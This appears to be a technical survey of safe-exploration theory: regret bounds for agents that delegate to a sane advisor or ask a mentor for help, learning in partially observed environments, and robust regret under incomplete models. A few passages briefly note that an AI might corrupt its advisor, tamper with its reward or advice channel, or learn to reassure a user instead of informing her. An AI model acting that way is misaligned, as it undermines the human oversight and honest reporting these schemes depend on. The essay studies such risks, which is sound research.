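This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such an advisor isn't sane. Kosoy has also studied advisors with a small probability of losing long-term value, but the 2019 algorithm would need a different test before it could rely on these advisors.

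### What the 2019 bound guarantees

Corollary 1 of Kosoy's paper gives two bounds, which hold whichever hypothesis on the list is true. The first limits the normalised regret:

Reg ≤ C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4).

The second limits the probability that the agent delegates more than K times in its whole existence:

P(D > K) ≤ C · Ξ · (1−γ)^(1/4) + (C/K) · [N⁶ · (ln N)³ · (1/ε + A)³ / (1−γ)]^(1/4).

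| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| γ | The discount factor, so that the horizon is about 1/(1−γ) |
| N | The number of hypotheses, at least 2 |
| A | The number of actions |
| ε | The advisor takes a long-term optimal action with a probability above this |
| τ | The price of recoverable mistakes, averaged over the hypotheses; under a given hypothesis, one such mistake loses at most about (1−γ) times its price |
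| D | The number of steps that the agent delegates |
| K | Any whole number above zero |
| C | A fixed constant whose value the paper does not give |

Both bounds require a horizon long enough that 1−γ is at most (τ+1)³ · min(ε, 1/A) / (N² ln N). The agent also has to know γ in advance, because η and T depend on it.

As γ approaches 1, the regret bound falls to zero, so an agent with a sane advisor can learn a class of environments that contains traps, without resets. This is evidence against the claim that regret bounds only work where nothing can go permanently wrong.

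The guarantee improves slowly, though. If τ stays the same, halving the regret bound requires a horizon 16 times as long, and the bound grows steeply with the number of hypotheses. A horizon 10,000 times as long allows only about ten times as many delegations to the advisor, so the share of steps that need a human tends to zero.

### Does the proof smuggle the assumption back in?

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) preceded the 2019 paper and has the same rate. Michael Cohen, the first author of the *Curiosity Killed* paper, pointed out in a comment that one of the proofs in Kosoy's 2017 paper assumes, "without loss of generality", that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. He suspected that this limits the result to ergodic environments, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. If so, the theorem would be empty, because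 such environments have no traps. No one replied to his comment.

The suspicion seems to be mistaken, because an agent that can reach every state from the start may still be unable to return. In the two-state example, the agent can reach the second state from the first but can never go back, so the environment meets the proof's condition and still contains a trap. The condition removes only states the agent could never enter, which cannot affect its regret. Cohen also remarked that this might leave a single state, but that happens only if no action leads out of the starting state.

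Kosoy raises a more serious reservation in the same post. She says that requiring the advisor never to lose long-term value is unrealistic for humans, and that it makes the theory unsuitable for the purpose she cares about most, using AI to prevent catastrophes. To meet the requirement, the advisor must already be able to avoid every avoidable catastrophe. If a perfect agent could stop a pandemic that the advisor would let happen, the advisor loses long-term value by doing nothing and so fails the requirement.

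The requirement also covers manipulation, such as an AI corrupting its advisor or tampering with the channel that carries its advice or reward. The 2017 theorem allows for such corrupt states, but it assumes that the advisor's own actions never lead into one and that safe actions give up very little value.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an older version that Kosoy's 2017 post builds on, makes a different assumption. The advisor knows the reward and the agent doesn't, and the advisor may make mistakes, even fatal ones, as long as worse actions are less likely. A reader asked how the agent can avoid traps if its advisor might fall into one, and the reply confirmed that the advisor might. The theorem deals with this by requiring the advisor to become more reliable as the horizon t grows, with the parameter that measures reliability growing faster than t^(2/3). It is hard to see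 why a human advisor would make fewer mistakes just because the AI is planning further ahead.

The same essay points out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. As with the two buttons, somebody has to know beforehand which action is fatal.

### Learning from similar cases

Kosoy's theorem assumes a finite world and a finite list of hypotheses about it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues assume neither in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026). Their agent sees a state described by n numbers, such as the measurements of a spot on an X-ray, and may never see exactly the same state twice. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The environment never resets, and the agent never observes a reward.

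Here, regret instead means the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and follows its own policy. If the agent goes to hell, the regret is nearly all the available reward if the mentor would have gone to heaven, but zero if the mentor would have gone to hell too.

The agent relies on what the paper calls local generalization instead of a list of hypotheses. Local generalization means that the mentor's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. More precisely, if the agent applies what it learned in one state to another state at distance d, the probabilities of what happens next differ by at most L·d from what they would be if the mentor chose the action, where L is a fixed number.

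A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records only size, and a better description has to place the two spots far apart. The agent must be able to measure how far the present case is from the nearest earlier one, but it does not need to know L or the full description.

The agent first predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the most similar earlier case in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action. If that case is close enough, the agent acts on its prediction; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep its predictions accurate.

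The total harm depends on how often the agent acts on a wrong prediction and how much harm each one can do. As an example, suppose that n and L are both 1, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Over 10,000 steps, the agent makes about 10 wrong predictions, and each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, so the total is at most about 0.1. Over 100 million steps, it makes about 100 wrong predictions, but its standard for "close enough" is a hundred times stricter. Each wrong prediction then adds at most 0.0001, so the total is at most about 0.01.

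Safety requires total regret to fall, because small risks add up over many steps even when the average falls. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved a result of this kind for safety alone. Their agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. As the number of steps grows, its regret compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks the mentor questions both go to zero.

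The later paper adds reward. An agent that is very unlikely to stray from the situations the mentor would reach also earns nearly as much as the mentor would, because even an agent that fails completely loses at most one unit of reward per step. Over T steps, the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero and the agent eventually needs almost no help.

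How soon this happens depends heavily on n. With the same factors left out, the average regret falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps if each state is described by one number, but after 10²² steps if it is described by ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

| | Kosoy (2019) | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
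| States | Finitely many | Possibly infinitely many |
| What the agent starts with | A finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor | A class of policies that includes the mentor's, and a measure of similarity |
| The advisor or mentor | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | May make any mistake |
| Standard of comparison | The optimal policy | The mentor |
| Reward | Known for every state | Never observed |

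Plaut and colleagues have relaxed the assumptions about the world and the advisor, but their guarantee is weaker. Kosoy's agent can become close to optimal even if its advisor is safe but clumsy. Plaut and colleagues' agent isn't guaranteed to become better than its mentor, and it inherits whatever risks the mentor takes. The bound in Kosoy's Corollary 1 depends on the number of hypotheses and not the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues write that it grows linearly with the number of states.

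Plaut and colleagues also make a demanding assumption about similarity. The agent must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation as unfamiliar, and they acknowledge that this is a major open problem. But some such assumption is necessary, because they cite a proof that without local generalization an agent cannot avoid catastrophe, even with a mentor and an otherwise learnable class of policies.

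### Plans that the advisor does not understand

Suppose an AI could design a new type of nuclear reactor. Each action, such as sending a drawing or ordering a valve, is harmless enough, but the danger comes from the finished design. The advisor is a competent engineer who doesn't understand the design.

If the design is good but the engineer has no chance of producing it, the second condition of sanity fails, and the agent has no guarantee of reaching the best result. Comparing the agent only with the best policy made up of actions the advisor might take restores a guarantee, but to a lower standard. The agent would then never build a reactor that no engineer would build, whether brilliant or disastrous.

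If the design is bad, the engineer might order the last valve without realising what it completes. That would be a fatal action by the advisor, so the first condition fails, and lowering the standard would not make it hold.

It matters whether the human acts or only approves the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues say that schemes in which a mentor blocks dangerous actions as they come up are better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise the danger. But they suspect that in a complex environment a mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger when someone else proposes them. The theorems of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues rely on what the advisor would do, so they don't carry over to an agent that only asks a person to approve its plans, as some deployed agents do.

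One response is to judge the advisor by his or her beliefs. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a result for advisors who are uncertain about the environment. If the agent has reason to treat the advisor's beliefs as well calibrated, it approaches the best performance possible according to those beliefs. For example, if the advisor is an engineer who thinks there is a 1% chance that the reactor will melt down, the agent takes that chance properly into account. The result gives no protection against a failure the advisor has never thought of. Kosoy's essay calls this arguably the best one can expect, which is right from the advisor's point of view, since nothing else he or she could do looks better.

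In a March 2021 note, Kosoy proposed a weaker requirement called the Hippocratic principle. An AI should not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user had carried on alone. If an engineer working alone would put her risk of failure at 30%, the AI may help in any way that leaves the risk at 30% or less. She doesn't have to be able to avoid every trap, because the AI is compared against her own chance of falling into one.

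The accompanying algorithm, Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, is again a form of delegation. The human and the AI share an output channel, such as a computer keyboard, and at each step the AI either acts or lets the human act. The human also keeps reporting a timeline of her estimated probabilities that she will have succeeded, have failed or still be working after an hour, a day or a month if the AI gives no more help after the report.

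At first the AI mostly watches the person. It learns what she tends to do and which actions she later regrets, which it infers when her reported chances get worse soon afterwards. Eventually it can predict how she will later judge an action better than she can, and it chooses accordingly.

The timelines address a weakness of simpler methods that keep an AI close to human behaviour. One such method, quantilization, picks at random from the best fraction of what a person might do. If the AI picks from the best tenth once, the result is still quite human. If it does so 20 times in a row, a person would match that run by chance only once in 10²⁰ attempts, so nobody can argue that the behaviour is safe on the grounds that it resembles a human's. A timeline gives the AI the user's estimate of how the whole project will end, so it doesn't have to optimize each step as hard as it can.

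This approach requires a new assumption, that the reports are well calibrated. When the engineer says she has a 30% chance of failing, she must fail about 30% of the time. People are often well calibrated about frequent events with quick results, such as tomorrow's rain. An engineer gets no such practice with a new kind of reactor, and a flaw that shows up after ten years can't inform any report made before then. An AI that learns which actions improve her reports could also learn to reassure her, unless the theory separately rules out manipulation.

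### Whether the new assumption is easier to meet

These theorems assume that the agent can consult someone who avoids traps, instead of assuming that there are no traps. In Kosoy's 2019 theorem, this person never makes a fatal mistake. Plaut and colleagues judge the agent against its mentor, including the mentor's mistakes. The Hippocratic proposal requires honest and accurate forecasts.

In familiar work, the assumption of a competent advisor is easier to meet than the assumption that there are no traps, because it concerns one person or team doing one kind of job rather than everything the agent could possibly do. It can be roughly true of an experienced pilot or system administrator, and records of past work can support it. If a team has carried out 3,000 comparable operations without a disaster, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of disasters is below one in 1,000. Kosoy's first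 condition requires a rate of zero, which no record can show, so the comparison with a fallible mentor is more usable.

The new assumption is hardly better than the old one for work that no person has done before, because nobody has a record of avoiding the traps in a technology that doesn't exist yet. Kosoy worries most about an AI that could go far beyond its advisors. The theorems therefore support a safety argument for an agent that takes over tasks from competent people, if the argument's other premises hold. One of these is that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, which even the pilot and the administrator don't.

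## Theorems for environments the agent sees only in part

The delegation theorems assume that the agent always sees the complete state of its environment, but a deployed agent rarely does. A shop's chatbot sees a customer's messages but not the customer's thoughts, and a coding agent works among files it hasn't opened. Theorists have also proved regret bounds that don't require full observability. These bounds cover POMDPs, where the agent gets only observations that depend on a hidden state, but they need some other assumption instead, usually that the observations eventually reveal the state.

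Hidden states also change what regret measures. The optimal agent in the definition knows every probability in the model, but it can't see the hidden state either. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers are fraudsters whose messages look exactly like everyone else's, and refusing everybody would cost more than the fraud does. The optimal agent then serves everybody. A chatbot that does the same has zero regret, although it pays every fraudster. A regret bound for a POMDP limits only the harm that an agent with the same observations could have avoided.

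### Why hidden states make planning and learning hard

Even an agent that knows all the rules may be unable to work out what to do. In an MDP it can plan backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each state, which is quick if there aren't too many states. In a POMDP the best action may depend on everything the agent has done and seen. With ten actions and ten possible observations, there are 10²⁰ histories after ten steps. The agent can replace the history with a belief state, but Dobson, Jog and Shiu point out in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) that a fine enough grid of belief states also has exponentially many points. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that exact planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

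Learning the rules is hard for a separate reason, which more computing power doesn't remove. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a combination lock. Suppose an episode has 12 steps and the agent can press any of ten keys at each step. The agent starts in a good state. Each of the first 11 steps has one right key, and pressing any other key puts the agent in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states look identical until the last step, when the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

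If the agent could see its state, it would need at most 100 episodes to open the lock, because each failure would rule out one key at one position and there are only 99 wrong keys. Without seeing the state, it learns from each failure only that the whole code was wrong. There are 100 billion codes, so it needs about 50 billion episodes on average. The environment has only two hidden states and ten actions, yet the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the code, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

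### The password game

Kosoy's password game produces the same difficulty without resets or traps. A wrong password sends the agent back to the start, and the right one takes it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there. If the password has n+1 binary digits, the agent needs about 2ⁿ attempts on average, although the game's description is only about n bits long.

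A regret bound such as K·τ·√T can't hold for every partially observed environment. Here K is the length of the environment's description, τ is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another, and T is the total number of steps. For a password of 100 binary digits, the bound is about 10,000·√T, which would limit the agent's loss to a tenth of the available reward after ten billion steps. But ten billion steps allow only 100 million attempts at a password with about 10³⁰ possibilities, so the agent has almost certainly earned nothing. Bounds with higher powers of K and τ also fail for long enough passwords, because the number of n-digit passwords, 2ⁿ, eventually exceeds any such power.

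Whether this game has hidden states depends on how one describes it. If the state is the string typed so far, the agent sees it, but there are 10³⁰ states. If the state is the position in the password and whether every digit so far is right, there are only 200 states, but the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Ordinary MDP bounds grow with the number of states, so under the first description they hold but are too large to be useful.

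As a remedy, Kosoy proposes separating an environment's structure from the random information in it, such as a password, which only brute force could discover. A bound could then grow polynomially with the structure and exponentially only with the random part. This is a direction for research, and she doesn't present it as a theorem.

### What the observations have to reveal

Liu and colleagues exclude the lock by requiring that observations carry some information about the state. They call such environments weakly revealing. The definition uses the emission matrix, a table of the probability of each observation in each state. For a machine that is either sound or worn, with a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the table looks like this:

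| | Machine is sound | Machine is worn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "sound" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sensor reads "worn" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An environment is α-weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least α at every step. The smallest singular value is the factor by which the matrix shrinks a difference between states in the worst case. The difference between "certainly sound" and "certainly worn" is (1, −1). Multiplying it by the matrix gives (0.8, −0.8), so 80% of the difference remains in the readings. No other direction shrinks more, so α is 0.8.

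If the sensor is instead right 51% of the time, the difference becomes (0.02, −0.02) and α is 0.02. A majority vote over three readings from the good sensor identifies the machine's condition correctly 97% of the time. With the poor sensor, a majority vote takes about 6,800 readings to be right 95% of the time, and the machine's condition must not change during those readings. If a sensor is right 50% of the time, α is 0 and the condition fails, as it does for the lock.

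With more than two states, the condition requires that any two mixtures of states with no state in common produce different observations, not just any two individual states. If a third state of the machine gave readings exactly halfway between those of a sound machine and a worn one, the agent could never distinguish it from an even mixture of the two. The condition can therefore hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as states.

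The algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, works in episodes:

1. List every model of the right size that is α-weakly revealing.
2. Among the models still on the list, find the one that promises the highest reward, and adopt the policy that would achieve it.
3. Follow this policy for one episode and record the actions and observations.
4. Keep only the models that explain all the data so far nearly as well as the best model does. Then return to step 2.

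If the chosen model is too optimistic, the agent gets less reward than the model predicts. Reward depends on the observations, so the data are then evidence against the model, and the agent eventually removes it from the list. The weakly revealing condition ensures that important errors about the hidden states show up in the data soon enough.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the total regret over k episodes is at most

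poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α, log(k/δ)) · √k.

Here S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the length of an episode, and "poly" stands for a fixed polynomial. The average regret therefore tends to zero. The number of episodes the agent needs to find a policy within ε of the optimum is a polynomial in the same quantities, divided by ε².

The theorem is about how much experience the agent needs, and it doesn't make the computation feasible. In step 2, the agent has to solve the planning problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved hard, and it has to do so for a huge set of models. In a simple implementation, the running time is exponential in HS²A + HSO. With ten states, ten observations, five actions and 20 steps, this exponent is 12,000, ignoring constants.

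### What a weak or slow signal costs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on α for the whole class. If there are many possible observations, the best known algorithms need about S²OA/(α²ε²) episodes, leaving out the horizon and logarithms. In the worst case, every algorithm needs at least about S√O·A/(α²ε²). Both bounds are proportional to 1/α², so moving from the 90% sensor to the 51% sensor multiplies both by 1,600.

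In many environments, it takes a series of observations to reveal the state. Liu and colleagues extend their condition to the next m observations, with the agent choosing actions in between. Their bound then grows with Aᵐ, where A is the number of actions, and they show that some environments require at least about Aᵐ⁻¹ episodes. Chen and colleagues obtain the same factor multiplied by 1/(α²ε²) and by terms for the numbers of states and observations. With ten actions, each additional observation needed to reveal the state multiplies the worst-case number of episodes by ten.

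A delay also changes how fast average regret can fall. When one observation is enough, regret over T episodes can grow like √T. When it takes two or more, Chen and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least like T^(2/3) in the worst case, unless the agent accepts regret that is exponential in the horizon. This is because the actions that reveal the state may earn no reward. In their example, an agent entering a code can stop to take a test that gives some evidence of whether the code is correct so far, but the test ends the episode with no reward. Ignoring constants, reaching an average regret of 1% takes 10,000 episodes if regret grows like √T and a million if it grows like T^(2/3).

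### Seeing the state afterwards

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, need no condition on α. They assume that, during training, the agent finds out after each episode which hidden states it passed through. This is realistic for a robot that trains in a simulator, because the simulator records every position. It is also realistic for software that assigns jobs to servers in a data centre, because the length of a job, though unknown in advance, is known once the job has finished.

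The algorithm estimates the rules by counting what happened in each hidden state, and adds a bonus to the reward of states it has rarely visited, much as UCB does for slot machines. It needs about (SOH⁵ + SAH⁴)/ε² episodes, and Lee and colleagues show that growth in proportion to SO/ε² is unavoidable. With hindsight, the agent sees after each failed attempt at the combination lock where it pressed the first wrong key, so it again needs at most 100 episodes.

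The agent's final policy still has to work from observations alone. If its sensor is right 51% of the time, even the best possible policy may be poor, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent's policy will come close to it. The theorem also assumes a planner that can solve any POMDP. Lee and colleagues note that fast planners exist for many special classes and that developers could use approximate ones, with a weaker guarantee.

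### When a finite memory is enough

In a regular decision process, what happens next may depend on the whole history, but a machine with finitely many states can track everything in the history that matters. An agent that remembers the right things can therefore work out the state. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gives an example in which an agent crosses a two-row grid and meets an enemy in every column. Each enemy prefers one row or the other, and the preferences change whenever the agent runs into an enemy. The agent needs to remember only which column it is in and which set of preferences currently applies.

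Their algorithm first learns the memory device from many episodes of random actions, then treats its internal states as the states of an MDP and plans in the usual way. Unlike the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, it runs in polynomial time. The polynomial includes three quantities that describe how hard the environment is to explore:

- Reachability is the smallest chance of getting to any attainable state by acting at random, within as many steps as there are states.
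- Distinguishability measures how different the consequences of two states are under random actions.
- The degree of determinism is the probability of the rarest observation that can follow an action.

Ronca and De Giacomo prove that an algorithm can't do without any of them, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

The grid has a reachability of one half, while the 100-digit password game has a reachability of around 10⁻³⁰, so the theorem's bound on the number of episodes is far too large to be useful there. The two results are therefore consistent, but the assumption excludes much more than password games. A coding agent that typed at random would almost never produce a working program, and the states that matter are those in which it has one. Kosoy considers the condition an interesting place to start but clearly not general enough.

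### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has made planning easier and the assumptions simpler to check. Dobson and colleagues call an environment decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with at least a fixed probability q, whatever the state is. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. The planner doesn't know which, but it can track the probability that each recent guess was the last correct one, and use this summary instead of the full history.

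The running time is quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Leaving out constants, it is a polynomial times (AOSH/ε) raised to the power log(H/ε)/q. The condition is weaker than the "observability" condition of earlier work. A computer can find the best q for a given emission matrix in polynomial time, whereas finding the corresponding number for observability is NP-hard. This helps a safety case because an engineer with a model can check the condition.

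However, the result covers planning, not learning. The combination lock is decodable with q equal to one half, since guessing "good" or "bad" by coin toss is right half the time. Planning is easy because the planner has the model, which includes the code. A learner would still need billions of episodes to find the code.

Learning also becomes easier if the hidden state is visible in training. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) studies a common method in robotics, in which developers train an expert that sees the state, then train a second agent to imitate it from observations alone. The paper cites a 2024 theorem by Cai and colleagues showing that access to the state allows learning with polynomial experience and computing time if the history of observations and actions always determines the state.

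Song and colleagues tested this condition on three simulated walkers: a humanoid, a dog and a simpler two-legged walker. Networks trained to predict the state from recent images kept making errors, especially early in an episode. The condition may therefore be too strict even for simulated robots, although imperfect training could also explain some of the errors. Imitation performed worse relative to ordinary reinforcement learning as the researchers added more random noise to the motors.

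### Intentions, unread files and delayed consequences

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of this theory, gives the example of a dialogue agent that observes what users write but not what they intend. Many users reveal their intentions over the course of a conversation, so a condition on several observations may hold for them. A fraudster tries to make that condition fail by imitating an honest customer. The closer the imitation, the more similar the two columns of the emission matrix become, and α falls to zero if the imitation is perfect.

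A fraudster can also change his methods once the agent has learned to recognise them, whereas these theorems assume fixed probabilities. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) addresses this problem for one learner facing an adaptive adversary, using policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have responded to a different policy. The paper still assumes a known kind of structure, and a determined fraudster has no reason to keep to it.

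Hindsight helps only partly. A shop discovers some frauds later, when a bank reverses the payment, but it may record others as honest sales. If the agent turned a customer away, the shop never finds out whether he intended fraud.

Unread files are a more favourable case, because the agent can open them. But the condition of Liu and colleagues is still demanding. Suppose each of ten files may or may not contain a setting that matters, and the agent can open one file per step. Two mixtures of states can give the same probabilities for the contents of any nine files and differ only in how the tenth relates to the rest, so the agent must read all ten to tell them apart. With at least ten actions available, the factor Aᵐ⁻¹ is at least ten billion. A real coding agent may learn far faster than this factor suggests, because it can search and the contents of files are related to each other. The condition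 is sufficient for learning but not necessary, so failing to meet it doesn't show that the agent can't learn.

Hindsight observability suits this case better. A developer who trains a coding agent on an isolated computer has a complete copy of the disk and can reveal it after each episode. But the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible states, and 300 files with one yes-or-no setting each have about 10⁹⁰. A second theorem by Lee and colleagues replaces the number of states with measures of structure, but it requires a class of models that contains the true one.

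An expert that already sees what is in a file has no reason to open it, so an agent trained to imitate the expert doesn't learn to open it either. Song and colleagues list this inability to encourage information-gathering as a known failure of training by imitation.

Delayed consequences are the hardest of these cases. If a flaw in a program shows up only after 20 further actions, with ten choices at each, the worst-case factor is 10²⁰. If it shows up six months later and the episode ended after an hour, the agent never observes it. Developers could wait and record the outcome, which would restore hindsight, and they could run many trials in parallel. They would still have to wait six months for the first results and know what to look for. Tests can shorten the delay for flaws that somebody has thought of.

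Regret bounds therefore don't require full observability. The theorems plausibly cover a narrow task in which developers can reconstruct the hidden state after each training run, such as repairing a limited kind of program in a sandbox. They don't cover an agent whose users are trying to deceive it, or one whose mistakes become known after training ends.

### Hidden states together with traps

Most of these learning theorems assume that the environment resets to its starting conditions after each episode. Ronca and De Giacomo give their agent an action that ends an episode and begins another, and they don't count the reward it loses while learning. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour for POMDPs without resets, but the experience it needs grows exponentially with a horizon-like quantity.

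Resets matter a great deal for an optimistic algorithm, because it acts on the most favourable model that fits the data. Given the two buttons, it would assume that one of them led to heaven and press that one. Without resets, it would have no second episode in which to use what it had learned.

An advisor could supply the missing knowledge about traps, but Kosoy's 2019 algorithm doesn't directly apply to POMDPs. It lets the agent take an action if a sane advisor might take it in the current state, and in a POMDP the agent doesn't know the current state. The advisor may also know more than the agent. Suppose an administrator deletes a directory because she remembers that there is a backup. The agent sees only the deletion, and later deletes a similar directory on a server that has no backup. A theorem that rules out such errors would need a criterion for actions based on what the advisor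 and the agent each believe. Kosoy's approach is to reduce the POMDP to a finite game over belief states, which requires incomplete models.

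## Theorems for environments that no single hypothesis describes

Most of the theorems so far assume realizability. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, consider this assumption unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. A bigger computer doesn't help, because the computer is also part of the world that the agent has to describe.

This problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. Suppose two trading programs each try to predict the other by simulating it. The first has to simulate the second, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. At least one of them has to use a simplified model of the other.

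Kosoy addresses this with incomplete models, which can be finite and still be true of an infinite world because they leave some things unspecified. But a model that specifies less may also let the agent guarantee less.

### The value an agent can guarantee

An incomplete model is a set of environments, any of which might be the real one. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and the agent knows only that between 40 and 60 of them are red. A bet pays $100 if the next ball drawn is red. A Bayesian agent must assign a probability to each possible number of red balls, and it values the bet at the average payoff under those probabilities. An agent with an incomplete model considers every possible number and values the bet at its expected payoff in the worst case, which is $40. It values a bet on black at $40 too, whereas a Bayesian's two values must add up to $100.

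People often behave like the second agent. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the Ellsberg paradox, in which most people pay less for a bet on an urn of unknown composition than for the same bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour. They do so whichever colour they are betting on, and no choice of probabilities for the unknown urn can explain this.

Write Φ for the set of environments. The guaranteed value of a policy π is its expected value in the worst of them:

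G(π, Φ) = min EU(π, M) over all M in Φ.

The matching notion of regret, which I will call robust regret, compares the learner with the policy that has the best guarantee:

Reg(π, Φ) = max G(π′, Φ) over all policies π′ − G(π, Φ).

If Φ contains a single environment, robust regret is ordinary regret. If Φ contains more, robust regret compares the learner with an agent that knows Φ but not which environment in Φ it faces. A class of incomplete models is learnable if a single algorithm's robust regret tends to zero for every model in the class as the horizon grows.

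The newer theorems assume a harsher worst case, in which an imaginary opponent chooses again from the set at every step and may take into account everything the agent has done. The opponent usually represents whatever nobody can model, such as the weather or the habits of drivers, and rarely a real enemy.

Several incomplete models can be true at once, unlike complete hypotheses that make different predictions. If someone refills the urn before every bet with between 48 and 52 red balls, then "between 40 and 60" and "between 48 and 52" are both true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low robust regret on every model in the class will earn at least roughly the best guarantee among the true models, which here is $48 a bet. A designer can therefore put rough and precise models in the same class, and the rough ones won't limit the agent once it has had time to learn.

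Infra-Bayesianism is the wider theory of learning and decision that Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built on this rule since 2020.

### Dividing beliefs into cells

Incomplete models also offer a way to deal with the infinitely many belief states of a POMDP. Suppose an agent has to open one of two valves, and the wrong one will flood a room. Opening the right valve earns a reward of 1, the wrong one −9, and waiting 0. The agent can listen to the pipes as often as it likes without penalty, and each sound points to the right valve 80% of the time.

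If the agent's confidence in a valve is p, opening it has an expected value of p − 9(1−p) = 10p − 9, so the agent should open it only if p is above 90%. Starting from 50%, one sound raises its confidence to 80%, a second matching sound raises it to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. With enough listening, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum value of 1.

Kosoy's construction divides the possible values of p into K equal cells and, after every step, lets the opponent choose the exact value within the current cell. The highest cell runs from 1−1/K to 1. The opponent can keep the agent's confidence at 1−1/K, where opening the valve is worth 10(1−1/K) − 9 = 1 − 10/K.

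| Number of cells | Highest cell | Guaranteed value of opening | Highest possible chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90–100% | 0 | 10% |
| 20 | 95–100% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 99–100% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9–100% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

With ten cells, further listening gains nothing. Another sound would raise the agent's confidence from 90% to 97%, but both values are in the same cell, so the opponent can reset it to 90%. Opening the valve is then worth no more than waiting. An agent that waits forever has zero robust regret, even though it gets none of the value of nearly 1 that was available. A bound on robust regret limits only how far the agent falls short of the guaranteed value in the third column.

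An agent that opens the valve will usually do better than its guarantee, because nothing in the pipes lowers its confidence to the bottom of the cell. But the theorem doesn't cover this extra performance, so a safety case can't count on it.

Coarse cells can also stop the agent from learning. Suppose each sound is right only 51% of the time. With 100 cells, the first sound raises the agent's confidence from 50% to 51%. A second raises it to just under 52%, which is still in the same cell, so the opponent can return it to 51%. The agent's confidence never gets past that cell, and its guaranteed value is 0 instead of 0.9. In the real room, a patient listener could still learn. A designer could avoid this problem by using much thinner cells or by counting a few thousand sounds as one step.

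The number of cells grows quickly with the number of hidden states. With ten valves instead of two, a belief consists of ten probabilities, and dividing each into hundredths gives trillions of cells. The agent also has to know how reliable the sounds are to tell which cell it is in. If it has to learn their reliability, it again needs some condition on what the observations reveal.

### Bandits with an unpredictable part

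In 2018 the cell construction was a proposal without a regret bound. Kosoy's thesis proves bounds for the simplest case, bandit problems.

One of her examples is a city that chooses its traffic light settings each day. Residents of one district drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total but not the split.

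Neither of the usual bandit theories covers this case. Stochastic bandit theory assumes fixed payout rates, but here the split keeps changing. Adversarial bandit theory allows for that change, but requires either a finite number of options or a reward that depends on the option in a regular way. Here the lights have infinitely many possible timings, and drivers may abruptly change their route when a red light becomes a few seconds longer.

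Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB, applies the optimism of UCB to guaranteed values:

1. Start with all the hypotheses.
2. Find the remaining hypothesis that promises the highest guaranteed value, and choose the option that achieves it.
3. Repeat this option until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
4. Remove the hypotheses that don't fit this average, and return to step 2.

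Over N rounds, the total robust regret is at most about

(R/S) · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N,

leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that hardly grows with N. D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of independent conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. S is the sine of an angle between the outcomes a hypothesis allows and the boundary of all possible outcomes, so it is small when the two meet at a shallow angle. R measures roughly how much small errors in the data can be magnified. The average robust regret therefore falls to zero at the same rate as in ordinary bandits.

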